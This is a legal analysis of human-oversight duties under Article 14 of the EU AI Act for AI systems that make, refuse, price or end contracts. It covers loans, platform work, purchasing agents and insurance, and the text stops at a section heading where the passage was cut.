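# Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act and automated contractual decisions

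## How can an AI system bind people to a contract, and what does the AI Act regulate?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs and stop them. Businesses use computer systems to decide who gets a loan, which supplier gets an order or whose account to close. In an automated contractual decision, a computer system decides to make, refuse, price, change, perform or end a contract, and no person decides the individual case. How much control Article 14 gives people over such decisions depends on how the Act interacts with contract law, which is still mostly a matter for each Member State.

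### How a contract arises

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. It is usually formed when one side makes an offer, a proposal complete enough that the other side can accept it with a plain "yes", and the other side accepts. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) writes in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting that contracts come about through "expressions of will that are communicated between the parties". Lawyers in much of continental Europe call such an expression a declaration. It needs no particular words. A click on "order now" is enough, and often so is sending the goods. Because courts cannot directly observe what the sender intended, they mostly read a declaration as a reasonable recipient would have understood it.

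As a rule, an offer or acceptance also has to reach the other side before it takes effect. A 2005 UN convention on electronic contracting has rules on when and where an electronic message counts as sent and as received, according to UNCITRAL's summary. Until a declaration arrives, its sender can usually withdraw it. Once a matching acceptance has arrived, there is a contract, and neither side can end it unless the contract or the law gives it a right to.

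Many commercial messages invite offers rather than make them. The same convention, in its article "Invitations to make offers", generally treats a proposal this way if it is open to anyone online and addressed to nobody in particular. A web shop that lists a bicycle at €400 has therefore not yet offered to sell it. The customer's order is the offer, and the shop's confirmation is the acceptance. If software sends the confirmation, its message completes the contract.

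### When a machine sends the declaration

An AI system has no legal personality. It cannot own anything, owe anything or appear in court, so it can never be a party to the contract. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools without a will of their own and links what they produce to a person, ordinarily the one who uses them. (The rules that pick out that person, which lawyers call attribution, matter most when something goes wrong.)

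The simplest example is a vending machine, whose owner decides once, in advance, to sell a can to anyone who inserts the right coins. The machine carries out that decision at every sale, and nobody doubts that each buyer has a contract with the owner. Lawyers extended this reasoning to the systems that companies' computers used in the 1990s to exchange standard orders, then to websites, shopping bots, smart devices that reorder supplies and trading algorithms. Under the 2005 convention, a contract made by an automated system can be enforceable even if no human reviewed what the system did. Similarly, under the Model Law, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024, a lack of human review is not enough on its own to deny that the contract is valid. The Model Law is a template for national legislators and has no force until a state enacts it. It is based on the assumption that ordinary contract law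 already applies to machines, and it mainly removes doubts about this.

The vending-machine analogy is harder to apply to AI, because the machine's owner foresaw every sale it could make. As UNCITRAL describes it, an AI system can pursue a set objective rather than only repeat predefined actions, and its output may be predictable only within a range of probabilities. For example, it may order a component from a supplier nobody at the company has heard of. UNCITRAL concedes that tracing such an output to the will of a particular party may be difficult. But it says that the user need not know of the individual operations, and that a surprising outcome does not by itself stop the law from treating the act as the user's.

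A proposal made during the drafting would have inferred the user's state of mind from how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. UNCITRAL left that out of the final text and left judges to identify the relevant factors case by case. The will behind an AI system's declaration is therefore only the will to use the system for that sort of business. The rule is easier to defend as an allocation of risk, under which whoever uses a system in trade bears the risk of what it produces. The position in England looks similar. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the Law Commission's 2021 conclusion that existing law can support "smart legal contracts", in which computer code performs some or all of the obligations, although questions about formation, interpretation and remedies remained open.

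UNCITRAL deliberately avoids the word "decision" for what these systems do, because it might suggest an independent will. The AI Act, however, lists "decisions" among the outputs of an AI system. The word is convenient and need not imply that the system has anything like a will.

### Three kinds of decision, and three cases

An AI system can decide whether to contract and on what terms, make the contract, or take decisions under an existing contract. Three invented cases show why the differences matter.

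A consumer applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender uses an AI system that it bought from a software company. The system estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and within seconds either refuses the loan or sets an interest rate. No employee reads the application. If the system approves the loan, it sends a binding loan agreement for the applicant to accept.

Here the decision whether to lend comes before any contract, and if the applicant is refused, no contract is made. Contract law therefore offers a rejected applicant little help, since businesses are generally free to choose their customers, within limits such as discrimination law. Yet the refusal may be what the applicant most wants a person to review. The lender could also separate the loan decision from the making of the contract by keeping the scoring system and having an employee send every agreement. A person would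 then make the contract, but the system would still determine who gets a loan and at what price.

For example, a manufacturer might give an AI agent access to its stock records, its suppliers' catalogues, an email account and a monthly budget. One night, without being prompted, the agent forecasts a shortage of bearings, compares prices and sends an order to a supplier, whose system confirms it automatically. The two companies have a contract before their staff arrive for work.

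The agent has chosen the supplier and the terms and has also made the contract. Both declarations came from machines. The Model Law expressly covers contracts between two automated systems and contracts between a system and a human.

A self-employed tutor finds pupils under a contract with an online tutoring platform. An AI system that the platform built for itself tracks ratings, complaints and cancelled lessons. One evening, the system blocks the tutor's login and sends a notice that ends the contract.

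A notice of termination is also a declaration, but it needs no acceptance. It takes effect on the tutor once it arrives, provided that the contract or the law gave the platform the right to terminate. Systems can make many kinds of decisions under an existing contract. UNCITRAL's concept of "performance" includes changing and ending a contract and using the remedies agreed in it, and its examples include a system that rejects an insurance claim and one that fixes the time or place of a delivery. Some of these acts are purely physical or technical, such as UNCITRAL's example of a device that opens a valve to deliver through a pipeline. The platform's system blocked the tutor's login, a technical act that an employee can reverse with a click, but it also sent the notice, which was a legal act. Restoring the login does not obviously revive the contract.

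### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act regulates AI systems, much as other EU laws regulate lifts and toys. It does not regulate offers, acceptances and notices as such. According to The Global Legal Post's *European Union* overview, EU legislators saw AI as an engineering technique that manufacturers build into products, so they used the EU's established approach to product safety. Under that approach, manufacturers must show that a product meets certain requirements before they sell it, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. Product regulators check whether a lift is safe and leave it to others to decide whether the contract for its purchase is valid.

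The Act applies only to an "AI system". The definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates these systems from much ordinary software, so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. For example, a program that follows an employee's written rule to reorder paper whenever stock drops below fifty boxes does not infer its outputs. Its orders still bind the company, and the Model Law's definition of an "automated system" is broad enough to include the program.

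For AI systems proper, the strictness of the rules follows the risk, meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission describes four levels:

- The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and harmful manipulation.
- High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, logging, accuracy and human oversight.
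- Some systems carry duties of transparency. A chatbot's users, for instance, should learn that they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else, which is most of what is in use, faces no new rules.

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already requires third-party assessment under EU safety law. The second is when the system serves a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or consumer credit scoring. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

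The AI Act's risk levels do not track the legal effect of a system's actions in contract. The *Risk levels* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists customer service chatbots among the applications with few rules or none. But a chatbot with authority to grant refunds can commit its company to paying them.

The Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider creates an AI system, or commissions someone else to create it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. In the loan case, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The tutoring platform is both, because it built the system for its own use, and the manufacturer is the deployer of its purchasing agent. The loan applicant, the tutor and the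 supplier of bearings are parties, or would-be parties, to the contracts, but they are neither providers nor deployers of these systems.

Whether a system is high-risk then depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and marketing. The Commission's draft guidelines call for reading these materials together. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its purpose as including them. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them. A customer can also make a system high-risk. If the lender used a tool sold for sorting customer emails to score loan applicants, the lender could take on a provider's duties. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the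 Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Where AI agents fit

The manufacturer's purchasing system is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through outside tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The Act does not use the term. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions cover agents and that the ordinary rules therefore apply to them, but it calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

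Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a fuller description in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls on outside tools such as databases or payment services, and carries out intermediate steps without asking. It also changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. This ability to change things outside itself brings agents into contract law. A language model can draft an order, but an agent with access to the company's email account can also send it. The agents that Nannini and colleagues catalogue include customer service agents that process refunds and modify orders, and accounting agents that trigger payments.

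They also argue that the rules for an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, not on its internal architecture. Autonomy alone does not make a system high-risk. The purchasing agent acts with more freedom than the lender's scoring system, but that does not mean the Act requires closer human oversight of it.

UNCITRAL left human oversight out of the Model Law, which neither requires an overseer nor prevents other laws from requiring one. A system with an overseer still counts as automated. Suppose an employee of the manufacturer sees the order for bearings at eight in the morning and presses the stop button. The agent stops, but five hours earlier the order had reached the supplier and the supplier's confirmation had reached the manufacturer. Article 14 applies to kinds of system, while contract law is concerned with declarations,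 and it is not obvious that one affects the other.

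## What does Article 14 require, and of whom?

Article 14 does not apply yet. Providers of Annex III systems, such as the credit-scoring system in the loan case, must comply from 2 December 2027, and providers of high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set both dates. Until then no authority can enforce the Article, so any account of its requirements has to rely on the wording, the drafting history and non-binding guidance.

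The duties fall on two businesses. Under Article 14, the provider must build a system that people can oversee. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign suitable people to oversee the system and must use it as the provider instructs. The overseer, usually an employee of the deployer, has no duties under either article. Article 14 also does not give a rejected loan applicant the right to have a person review the refusal.

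### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee them for as long as they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively". The design must include suitable "human-machine interface tools", which in practice are the screens, alerts and controls an overseer uses to follow the system and act on it.

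According to Recital 73, a system should, where appropriate, have operational limits it cannot override, respond to its human operator, and help the overseer judge whether, when and how to step in. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. In the lender's system, an operational limit might be a maximum interest rate, and the help might be a flag on applications with unusual data.

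Paragraph 2 sets the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Commercial risks are not included, so Article 14 is concerned with the risk that the scoring system rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, but not with the risk that it lends too cheaply and the lender loses money. The provider has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

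Paragraph 3 divides oversight measures into those the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the deployer to carry out. The software company in the loan case could build a screen on which a credit officer can reopen any refusal. It could also tell the lender to have an officer re-examine fifty refusals a week. The company may use either type or both, but it must identify the measures before it sells the system.

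These measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a high-risk system with more autonomy needs stronger oversight. For example, a scoring system that refuses loan applicants while nobody is watching needs more oversight than one that only advises a loan officer.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
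- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers knowledge as well as controls because an override button is of little use to a credit officer who cannot tell why the system rejected someone. The provider is required only to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and that awareness may not make them better at catching errors.

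The overseer must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider can fit them to the system. A tool that scores one application at a time hardly needs an elaborate emergency stop, since the lender can stop sending it applications. But a provider probably could not leave out the ability to override individual refusals on the grounds that it would cost too much. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 has no such qualifier, and oversight by someone who cannot change any outcome would hardly be effective.

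Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. If a concert venue matched visitors' faces against a list of banned customers, assuming this were lawful, two employees would have to confirm a match before the venue cancelled anyone's ticket. Paragraph 5 does not cover a banking app that compares a customer's selfie with a passport photo, because the app only checks a claimed identity.

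### A power to intervene, not a decision in each case

Outside paragraph 5, nothing in Article 14 requires a person to decide individual cases, or even to look at them. Paragraph 4 covers what overseers must be able to do, whether or not they use that ability. The lender's system could therefore refuse applicants without anyone reviewing their cases and still comply with the Article, provided that its overseers understand the system, monitor it and can override it, and that this much oversight is commensurate with the risk.

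The law could have required either of two arrangements. Under prior approval, a decision takes effect only after a person has approved it. Under supervision, the system decides while a person watches and can step in. Many writers call these "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that people use the phrases for different things. They propose distinguishing the two by what causes the decision. A person in the loop is "constitutive", because the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is "corrective", because the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

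The two can look almost the same in daily work. Baum and Laux point to neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. On one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and on the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the lender's credit officer goes to lunch, refusals wait for approval under the first arrangement but go out under the second once the time to veto has passed.

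A supervisor's power to intervene also depends on timing. One who watches in real time can stop a decision, while one who reads the logs every Friday can only change how the system decides in future. A person can also set limits before the system runs and revise them later, which Baum and Laux count as a further kind of corrective control. They judge timing by whether the person can step in before the decision takes effect, however many hours that takes. If the lender holds the night's refusals until noon, an officer who arrives at nine can still prevent one, but if the system emails each refusal at once, the officer can only correct it afterwards. Article 14 does not mention such a delay, but the "commensurate" test may well require one where a wrong decision would be hard to repair.

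Baum and Laux conclude that human oversight in the legal sense is always a corrective role. The overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. An employee who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it is not exercising oversight, even though there is a human in the loop.

This fits most of paragraph 4 but goes slightly too far as a reading of the Act, although Baum and Laux do not set out to explain the Act's own terms. The passage on automation bias refers to systems that give recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so the legislators expected some overseers to be the people who decide. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. They warn that someone who takes part in a process may lose the distance needed to oversee it, and suggest that an independent colleague should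 then review the overall pattern of decisions. A provider or deployer may therefore choose prior approval as a way to comply, but Article 14 does not require it.

Paragraph 5 supports this conclusion. It bars the deployer from acting on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. The legislators could have used the same wording for loans and job applications but did not.

### Where the wording came from

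The legislators also had existing terms for different models of oversight. In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published voluntary ethics guidelines that described three. "Human-in-the-loop" meant that a person could intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. "Human-on-the-loop" meant that a person could intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. "Human-in-command" meant that a person could oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, including deciding not to use it or to override its output. The fourth ability in paragraph 4 is very close to this last model.

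The Commission's April 2021 proposal made oversight a legal requirement without naming any of the three models. It already contained the duty to design for oversight, the division between built-in measures and measures for the deployer, the five abilities and the two-person check. Parliament and Council softened parts of it by requiring overseers to "properly" understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, rather than "fully" understand all of them, and by adding the exemption from the two-person check. They also added the "commensurate" test. The final Act is stricter for deployers than the proposal, which required them to follow the instructions and monitor the system but not to appoint competent overseers.

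### What the deployer has to do

The duty to appoint overseers is now in the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The lender would fail this test if it gave the job to a trainee who needs a manager's permission to reverse a refusal. It would probably also fail if it gave one officer ten thousand files and no time to read them. Article 26 is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy because the overseer must actually have the competence. Since the Omnibus, the general rule only requires businesses to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

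Deployers must also take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and must monitor it on that basis. They must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. Article 14 requires only that someone be able to stop the system, whereas here the deployer must stop using it. This duty applies to the system as a whole and does not require anyone to reconsider a particular loan.

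If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the Act treats the institution as meeting the monitoring obligation when it complies with that law. This exception applies to many of the companies that score borrowers and price insurance, but its wording is narrow. It covers only monitoring and does not mention suspension. The duties to follow the instructions and to appoint competent overseers remain, so a bank that relies on its existing governance rules still needs a credit officer with the authority to overrule the system.

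Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that this duty under Article 27 falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment in life and health insurance. The duty therefore applies to the lender, whose assessment must describe how it implements human oversight measures according to the instructions for use (Article 27(1)(e)). The lender must also notify the authority of the results. Private employers that manage staff with AI do not have to do this assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that an occasional assessment suits AI agents badly, because their behaviour can change between assessments.

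### Must the deployer carry out the provider's measures?

Paragraph 3 of Article 14 allows the provider to leave oversight measures to the deployer. This works only if the deployer has to carry them out, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer does not have to. They say the duty to follow the instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the monitoring duty as requiring the deployer only to observe passively and to suspend use when risks arise. The only explicit duty on oversight is then to appoint competent people. If they are right, the software company could comply by telling the lender to re-examine fifty refusals a week, and the lender could lawfully ignore that instruction.

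The text does not support this. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to include the Article 14 oversight measures in the instructions for use, so a deployer that must follow those instructions must also apply the measures. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would make little sense if the deployer did not have to implement them. Article 27(1)(e), which Gardhouse and colleagues leave out when they quote the Article, also presupposes that the deployer implements the measures. In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), likewise reads Article 14(3) as meaning that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must implement them.

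A lender that re-examines no refusals when the instructions call for fifty a week therefore breaches Article 26(1), even if it has appointed an excellent officer. A lender whose officer has no authority breaches Article 26(2), whatever the instructions contain.

A narrower version of the objection still holds, because the duty to follow instructions is only as demanding as the instructions themselves. If the software company writes only "ensure appropriate human oversight", the lender has little to follow beyond the general duty to appoint someone suitable. Lenders often automate to save on staff, so a company that wants their business has little reason to prescribe labour-intensive checks. Article 14 should prevent the company from prescribing too little, but if it does so anyway, the breach is the company's as provider. The position is odder still when one company is both provider and deployer.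 If the tutoring platform's system is high-risk, the platform must follow instructions it wrote itself.

Detailed instructions can oblige the lender to do more than Article 14 requires. If the software company specifies that an employee must approve every refusal, the lender has to arrange that approval in advance under Article 26(1). The Commission may clarify some of this, since the Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions on which it must issue guidelines.

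### How could anyone check that oversight is effective?

A provider would normally rely on a harmonised standard, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, translates legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together in the draft prEN 18229-1. They have since split up these topics, and Part 1, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging.

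Human oversight has moved to Part 3 of the draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for providers and not for any particular sector. It is therefore unlikely to specify how many refused loan applications a credit officer should review. Following a draft standard also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

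The final version of Part 3 may come quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure under which an AI standard can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, leaving any comments for the next version. If the committee uses this procedure for Part 3, critics of the draft will have to wait for a second edition to have their comments addressed.

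In the meantime, AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, offers the most concrete advice. It usually recommends prior approval for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions. It discourages supervision after the event because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. This advice is cautious and sensible, but it goes beyond what Article 14 requires, and AESIA states that the guide is not binding. AESIA also suggests that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the person took, so that an inspector could see how often overseers disagree with the system.

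The agency's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. In AESIA's example, a system that helps to award aid to families proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct range. AESIA restricts the mode to testing and training because a planted error in live use could cause a real one.

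*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test compliance. The first is a checklist, which an auditor would use to ask whether the overseer has had training, whether anyone has explained automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers catch no errors. The second is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers measure how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override. This would provide much better evidence, but it is expensive, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody knows how often a company should repeat the experiment after software updates or staff changes. For some errors, people do not agree on the right answer because different definitions of fairness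 conflict.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments where its results are unclear. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if a company justifies it only afterwards. The forced-error mode seems a workable compromise, since a lender could run it in an afternoon. But AESIA sets no pass mark, so a lender whose credit officer finds six of ten planted errors cannot tell from Article 14 whether that oversight is effective.

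### When the rules start, and which systems escape them

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In the Omnibus recitals, the European Union says it delayed them because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new dates cover Articles 26 and 27 as well as Article 14. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products under Annex I, the Act's list of EU product laws, where those laws already protect people equally well.

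Many existing systems will be exempt even after the high-risk rules start. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page shows both the old cut-off, 2 August 2026, and the new one, which moves with the start of the high-risk rules. The postponement therefore gives companies more time and also extends the exemption to any Annex III system that reaches the market in the extra sixteen months. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

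The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so it removes the duty to appoint overseers as well as the duty to design for them. According to a recital of the Omnibus, it also covers later units of the same type and model if the provider lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off and the design has not changed. The lender could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and neither the lender nor the software company would have oversight duties under the AI Act.

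Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system from before the cut-off may never have had such an assessment, so there may be nothing to compare the change with. Lenders' scoring models need new data as the economy changes, and a company that retrains its model every few months will have to judge each time whether the change brings it under Article 14.

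## Which automated contractual decisions count as high-risk?

Whether Article 14 applies to an AI system depends on the system's intended purpose. If that purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, the provider must design the system for human oversight, even if it only advises the person who makes the contract. A system with no such purpose normally falls outside Article 14, even if it makes thousands of contracts a day.

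Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and gives a closed list of uses within each. Contracts are not a separate area. Most contractual decisions that qualify as high-risk concern work or "essential private services", a heading that includes credit and insurance. A few fall under other areas. For example, a private university's use of an AI system to choose its fee-paying students probably comes under education.

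A system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but few contractual decisions will qualify that way. A connected toy that orders its own batteries makes contracts, and EU safety law covers toys. But under the amended definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, software is a safety component only if it fulfils a safety function or its failure endangers people or property. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, software intended solely for automation or convenience has no safety function. A wrong battery order is also unlikely to endanger anyone.

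The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, which publishes compliance advice, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December, so many of the answers below depend on a draft that may change. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow the guidelines even though they are not binding.

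### Hiring, pay and dismissal

Point 4 of Annex III covers AI systems used to recruit and select people, to decide on the terms, promotion or termination of a work relationship, to allocate tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Its heading includes "access to self-employment", so the European Commission also applies it to freelancers and platform workers when an AI system controls their access to work.

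One of its examples is an online platform where consumers look for help with various tasks. An AI system ranks self-employed providers and determines which ones a consumer sees. A consumer who finds a plumber this way enters into an ordinary consumer contract, but the ranking system is high-risk because it affects who gets work.

Business purchasing can resemble hiring when the bidder is self-employed. In a footnote, the Commission excludes systems that evaluate tenders from Annex III, provided that they judge the proposal and do not in effect select or exclude the self-employed person who submitted it. This distinction is hard to apply to sole traders, because accepting a sole trader's proposal means hiring that person. A system that compares only prices and delivery dates is probably outside Annex III, but it would probably be covered if it also scored bidders on their reliability.

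Once someone is at work, a system is high-risk if it makes decisions that affect the "terms" of the relationship. The Commission defines these as the fundamental elements without which one of the parties might not have agreed to the contract, such as pay, working time and leave. A failure to act can also count as a decision. Routine management, such as assigning desks or setting lunch breaks within a shift, does not by itself make a system high-risk.

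In the draft's example on pay, a ride-hailing platform adjusts each driver's pay multiplier automatically. Drivers with lower passenger ratings or slower trips earn less per ride, and highly rated drivers get bonuses. People formally oversee the system, but the algorithm determines pay in practice and appeals rarely change the result. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because pay is a term of the work relationship. A system that sets only the passengers' fares can fall outside the high-risk category, as long as it does not influence working conditions such as pay. Where drivers earn a share of the fare, it's hard to see how a platform could meet that condition.

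Another example closely resembles the tutor's case. An online tutoring platform combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score for each self-employed teacher. If the score stays below four out of five for three weeks in a row, the system suspends the account for a month. If low ratings persist for another review period, it deactivates the account permanently. The Commission treats this as termination because the tutor can no longer take lessons, whatever the contract calls it. Lengthy or frequent suspensions may count too. (The Platform Work Directive has its own rules on such decisions.)

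This concept of termination differs from the one in contract law. If the platform had no right to end the contract, its notice might have no legal effect and the contract might continue, but the system that sent the notice would still be high-risk.

An AI-driven decision not to renew a fixed-term contract also counts as termination. But a system that only notifies a manager that a contract is about to expire, without evaluating anyone or suggesting what to do, can avoid high-risk status.

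### Credit

Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The European Commission takes creditworthiness to mean a person's ability and willingness to pay, which the lender's system in the loan case evaluates. A score also counts if it determines access to housing, electricity or telecommunications, so the rule extends to many contracts not usually considered credit.

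The company that runs the system may not be the one that makes the contract. For example, a credit agency may produce a score that leads a landlord to reject a tenant. The agency is then the deployer, and its overseer can correct the score but cannot grant a lease. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice considered a similar division of roles under data protection law.

Systems that assess only companies are outside point 5(b). According to the Commission, sole traders count as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But it then gives an example in which a system scores the owner of an unincorporated business without evaluating a natural person, because it uses only business data. This example is difficult to accept because the law makes no distinction between a sole trader and the business, so if the business cannot pay, the trader owes the money.

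The draft also excludes a company owner who personally backs the company's loan, on the grounds that the company is the main beneficiary. Point 5(b) does not require the person assessed to be the main beneficiary. A bank that checks whether the owner could repay the loan is evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness, and the owner could lose their home if the company fails.

A system that only calculates interest rates is not high-risk, even if it relies on a credit assessment from another system. If one system both assesses the borrower and sets the rate in an integrated process, as in the loan case, it is high-risk. A lender might therefore want to split its system in two. The part that scores applicants would remain high-risk, but the lender could argue that Article 14 no longer requires anyone to be able to override the interest rate. Elsewhere, the Commission says that it will assess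 split systems as a whole if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. That should defeat the lender's argument, although the Commission does not explain how this fits with the exclusion of systems that only calculate rates.

Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the type of credit. The Commission regards ordinary loans, mortgages and higher credit card limits as essential, but not premium credit cards, loans for leisure or travel, or margin lending, in which clients borrow against their investments. To avoid that classification, the provider has to show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services. If the €8,000 applicant wants to pay for a holiday, the application still goes through a high-risk system when the lender also uses that system for ordinary loans.

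The exclusion of travel loans seems doubtful. Point 5(b) mentions creditworthiness without limiting it to particular loans, and the draft treats access to financial resources as essential. A person refused a travel loan is denied that access, and a biased system could refuse the loan for the same reasons it would refuse a mortgage.

The Act explicitly excludes fraud detection systems from the high-risk category, but only if their main purpose is to detect fraud, for example by looking for forged payslips or identity cards. Such a system is exempt even if its output feeds into the credit assessment. The scoring system that uses this output remains high-risk, but an applicant who is wrongly flagged may lose the loan because of a system that nobody has to oversee under Article 14.

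Some systems used after the credit decision are also not high-risk. The Commission excludes those that only monitor existing loans for a bank's internal risk controls. It also excludes systems that handle complaints about a decision, unless they reassess creditworthiness. A lender could therefore use one AI system to refuse a loan and another to answer the complaint, and only the first would need a human overseer. The new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers separate protection.

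### Insurance

Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. It does not cover car or home insurance. According to the European Commission, it also covers private long-term care insurance, personal pension products and policies that pay off a loan if the borrower dies.

Insurers have less room to avoid the rule than lenders. A system that only sets premiums is high-risk even if another system assesses the risk. There is also no exception for fraud detection, so a pricing system with a feature that detects fraud remains high-risk as a whole unless that feature is really a separate system. The rule covers decisions to offer, change or revoke a policy.

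Insurance claims are the main gap in the high-risk category. The Commission excludes systems that check whether health insurance claims are valid or decide how much to pay, because it regards this as neither risk assessment nor pricing. It admits that the result may affect the customer's enjoyment of the insurance. Its definition of risk assessment also includes decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services, which insurers do by paying claims. The exclusion fits the ordinary meaning of risk assessment, which insurers carry out before they know whether anything will go wrong. But if an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, that decision may matter more to the patient than the premium.

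### Purchases, prices and other contracts

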